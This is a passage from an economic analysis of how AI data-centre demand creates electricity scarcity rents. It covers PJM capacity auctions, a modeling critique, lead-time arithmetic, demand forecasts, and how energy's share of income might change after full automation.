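SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, puts much of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They argue that PJM undercounts the capacity of existing plants by about 4 gigawatts, because it gives too little credit for the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air and for the protection against freezing that owners have added since a winter storm in 2022 knocked out many plants. SemiAnalysis estimates that the error cost customers about $12 billion over two auctions. Correcting it would have saved $6.7 billion in the first auction and reduced the capacity PJM bought by only 14 megawatts.

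The firm sells its model to clients, and not all of PJM's critics have accepted its figures. Figures from Bowring's company imply that data centres caused about $9.3 billion of the charges for the year starting in June 2025. Adding SemiAnalysis' $6.7 billion gives $16 billion, more than the whole bill of $14.7 billion. Both estimates can still be right, because the market was so tight that either less demand or more accurate counting would have lowered the price sharply.

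The undercount explains less of the latest result, because another 4 gigawatts would still have left PJM almost 3 gigawatts short in the July auction. Before that auction, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the price to reach the cap even if PJM found another 10 gigawatts (Utility Dive).

Boswall and colleagues also criticise the auction's design, saying PJM runs the only capacity market in the world that doesn't distinguish between new and existing plants, so raising the price enough to attract one new plant means paying every old plant more too. PJM now plans a one-time purchase that would avoid this. Its October 2026 proposal would have it start taking bids in March 2027, offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day (PJM, 2026). Buying 6,800 megawatts at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the $13.3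 billion that removing the cap would have cost in July.

PJM intends to charge the cost to areas where large users are growing. But the contracts would last even if the data centres never opened, and Boswall and colleagues warn that ordinary customers could then have to pay.

### A race between demand and construction

A simple calculation shows how much lead time matters. Suppose demand grows by g a year, nobody expected it to grow, and new capacity takes L years to build. The plants opening today are the ones that companies ordered L years ago for the demand they saw then, so:

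gap between demand and planned supply = (1 + g)^L − 1

| Unforeseen growth per year | One-year lead time | Three-year lead time | Five-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 73% | 149% |

When existing plants can't produce enough power to meet demand, the price has to rise until demand falls to match supply. If demand elasticity is 0.3, a 28% gap raises the price by about 125%, and a 5% gap raises it by about 18%.

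AI could shorten lead times, but it could also increase unforeseen growth in demand. If it halves a five-year lead time but doubles unforeseen growth from 5% to 10%, the gap is 27%, almost the same as before. If growth triples to 15%, the gap widens to 42%. AI therefore reduces the shortage only if it cuts lead times by a larger factor than it raises unforeseen growth. In the earlier example of an eight-year power project, doing the design and paperwork ten times faster made the whole project only 1.5 times as fast. That would offset a rise in unforeseen growth from 5% to at most about 7.5%.

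The calculation is pessimistic in that companies would start building for 5% growth after a few years of it, and they might build too much, as polysilicon producers did. But it is also optimistic, because expecting growth isn't enough to get supply built. PJM forecasts that its peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, or about 4% a year, and its shortage has persisted even though everyone knew about it. Investors also have to believe such a forecast and get permission to act on it.

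### How fast is data-centre demand growing?

AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Since mid-2024, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months, which is 130% growth a year. Total capacity is not necessarily growing that fast, because companies may be replacing several small sites with one large one.

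The same percentage growth in data centres' demand is harder to supply when they use a larger share of a country's electricity. If they use 5%, unforeseen growth of 30% in their demand raises total demand by only 1.5%. At 17%, the top of the range projected for the United States in 2030, it raises total demand by 5%, which is the growth rate in the first row of the table.

But demand forecasts can also be much too high. Developers often ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. The grid operator PJM lowered its demand outlook in January 2026, after its executives had warned of inflated forecasts (Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*). *Power & Renewables*, from the energy data company Enverus, counts 113.6 gigawatts of announced large users in PJM but only 28.5 gigawatts under construction. Lahvis and colleagues cite PJM's own check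 on its forecasts for summer 2025, which found that large users needed 12 to 14% more power than expected in two utility areas, while the expected demand didn't appear at all in three others.

Utilities cut their forecasts again in autumn 2026. Jefferies analysts calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts in its special purchase instead of 6,800 (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Revised forecasts may therefore close most of the gap in a few months, after high prices in four auctions failed to close it. In November, the market monitor and consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast, arguing that going ahead could cost customers billions unnecessarily (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

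Part of what customers now pay may therefore be a scarcity rent caused by expected demand that never materializes. Jefferies had attributed an earlier round of cuts to delays rather than weak demand, in which case the shortage would return later.

### Why AI companies keep buying

AI companies can afford very high electricity prices. The equipment in the one-gigawatt data centre from earlier sections costs $8 billion a year, or about $913 for every megawatt-hour the data centre uses. If its computing earns at least that much, the owner would rather pay $900 per megawatt-hour for electricity than switch it off. PJM buys about 0.94 megawatts of capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so at the capacity price cap this data centre adds about $110 million a year to the capacity bill, or 1.4% of its equipment cost.

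Scarcity rents last longer because AI companies are willing to pay high prices for power. Data centres barely cut their use when prices rise, so other customers have to cut back or wait for new plants. But AI companies can also pay for expensive power sources that can be built quickly. If they can build solar panels and batteries beside a data centre for $100 to $110 per megawatt-hour, they have no reason to keep paying much more than that for grid power. Households, which can't easily leave the grid, also benefit if data centres leave it.

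Flexible use could ease the shortage sooner than new plants. If the data centre agreed to pause whenever power ran short, PJM would not need to buy capacity for it. Each idle hour wastes about $0.9 million of equipment time, so saving $110 million would justify up to 120 idle hours a year. The national estimate discussed earlier assumed only 22. Under a PJM proposal, new large users could have to cut their use during shortages if they don't bring their own capacity and aren't covered by PJM's special purchase (Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). At today's prices, many owners should volunteer, but the amount customers offered to cut in the July auction fell slightly, to about 7 gigawatts.

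More efficient computing helps too. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, but that demand for computing has grown faster. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it. How much this matters depends on energy's share of the cost:

- **Energy is 14% of the cost, as now.** A 40% efficiency gain makes computing 4% cheaper. If demand for computing has an elasticity of 2, people use about 8% more and power use still falls by 23%.
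- **Energy is nearly the whole cost, as Altman predicts.** The same gain makes computing 29% cheaper. People use almost twice as much, and power use rises by 40%.

New chips usually make computing cheaper in other ways too, so the rebound today is probably larger than in the first case. Even so, efficiency should reduce energy rents for now, though it may eventually increase them if Altman is right.

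### The next five years

Scarcity rents will probably last until about 2030 in places that are short of firm power. Buyers have already reserved most of the gas turbines due by then, new large reactors can't be finished in time, and enhanced geothermal companies hope to have about a gigawatt of capacity. AI can speed up upgrades and grid studies, but most of the plants that will open by 2030 are already in a queue or under construction.

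If demand keeps growing and supply does not, PJM could be short of power on more than 13 days a year, according to the worst case in a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator (DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). PJM's standard is one day in ten years. Recent cuts in demand forecasts make this worst case less likely.

The rents could end sooner if the AI boom slows, if data centres accept pauses or if many of them build their own solar power. Only a slowdown in the boom would require no new equipment or rules. Rents should be smaller and end sooner in places like Texas, where developers can connect quickly, than in PJM.

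### After a decade or more

Ten years is long enough to build turbine factories, solar farms and probably several series of reactors. If governments let companies build, the price of power should fall to the cost of power from a new plant, but owners of cheaper old plants would still earn rents. Suppose new firm power costs $100 per megawatt-hour and an old plant can run for $40. The old plant's owner still earns $60 per megawatt-hour because nobody can build another plant that runs as cheaply. Faster construction keeps the price from staying above $100, but only cheaper new plants can bring it below that, so AI's effect on costs will matter more over decades than its effect on lead times.

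If generation does become elastic, rents will move to whatever else is scarce:

| What is scarce | What limits new supply | Who would collect the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid access | Transmission lines can take ten years or more | Plants and data centres that already have connections |
| Sites | Few have power, water and local consent | Landowners |
| Chips | New factories take years to build and perfect | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
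| Minerals | New mines are slow and the best ore is limited | Mine owners and governments that charge royalties |
| Permits | Officials decide how many to issue | Current holders, or the government if it auctions them |

Grid access is already scarce. In PJM's calculation without the price cap, capacity in northern Illinois would have cost $777 per megawatt per day instead of $555, because power lines can't bring in enough from elsewhere. Local plants would have earned the extra $222 because of their location. Enverus estimates that land for a data centre can become more than 20 times as valuable as it gets closer to having power. Enverus sells data to developers and gives no details of the estimate, but a large increase is plausible when a lack of power keeps a $40 billion data centre from opening.

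Chipmakers could gain the most from cheap energy. If electricity became free, a data-centre company's costs would fall by 13 to 15%. If chips were still scarce, buyers would compete for them with the money they saved, and chipmakers could raise prices until they had taken all of it. That rent would last until somebody built more chip factories.

Judging by Binder's estimates, minerals look less important. Permit rents are the easiest to remove, since a government can issue more permits. But companies that already have permits and homeowners who don't want a power line nearby would lose money, so both have a reason to object.

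### After full automation

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models incomes in an economy where computing power can replace people in every valuable task. In the model, output grows in proportion to computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, so nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given and includes no fixed supply of energy, so his main model can't show whether energy owners would take a large share of income.

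*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) allows for this possibility more directly. In one version of its model, production also needs an input in fixed supply. As machines become plentiful, this input holds back growth and wages fall further, while the input's owners gain. The input could be land or minerals, but it represents energy only if nobody can expand the energy supply.

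How much its owners gain depends on how easily producers can use something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In a standard production model:

fixed input's income ÷ all other income ∝ (other inputs ÷ fixed input)^((1 − σ)/σ)

The table assumes that the fixed input starts with 5% of all income:

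| Elasticity of substitution | Its share when other inputs grow 10-fold | Its share when they grow 100-fold | Total output after 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 17 times |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 79 times |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 91 times |

If other inputs are hard to substitute for the fixed input, its owners end up with most of the economy, and output can never grow more than 20-fold. If substitution is easy, their share falls to 0.5%, but their income still rises to more than nine times its original level because the economy is 91 times as large.

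Energy probably belongs near the first row at any moment, since a robot or chip without power produces nothing. But people can increase the supply by building more solar panels, and they would run out of land for them only after about eight doublings. Until then, energy would cost about as much as the panels, other equipment and land needed to produce it. Companies that bought power plants expecting permanent scarcity rents could lose their investment, as the owners of old gas wells did after the shale boom.

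Temporary shortages would still be possible and could be severe. If the economy doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, and nobody planned for the growth, a one-year delay in energy supply would leave demand at twice supply. Good forecasts would matter more than they do now, even though construction would be much faster.

The lasting rents would go to those who own land and minerals or hold permission to build. Desert land would start out cheap because it has few other uses, but it would become more valuable as solar panels spread. A government could tax land rent without reducing the amount of land. Taxing the temporary profits of power plants or chip factories is riskier, because those profits pay for new plants and factories.
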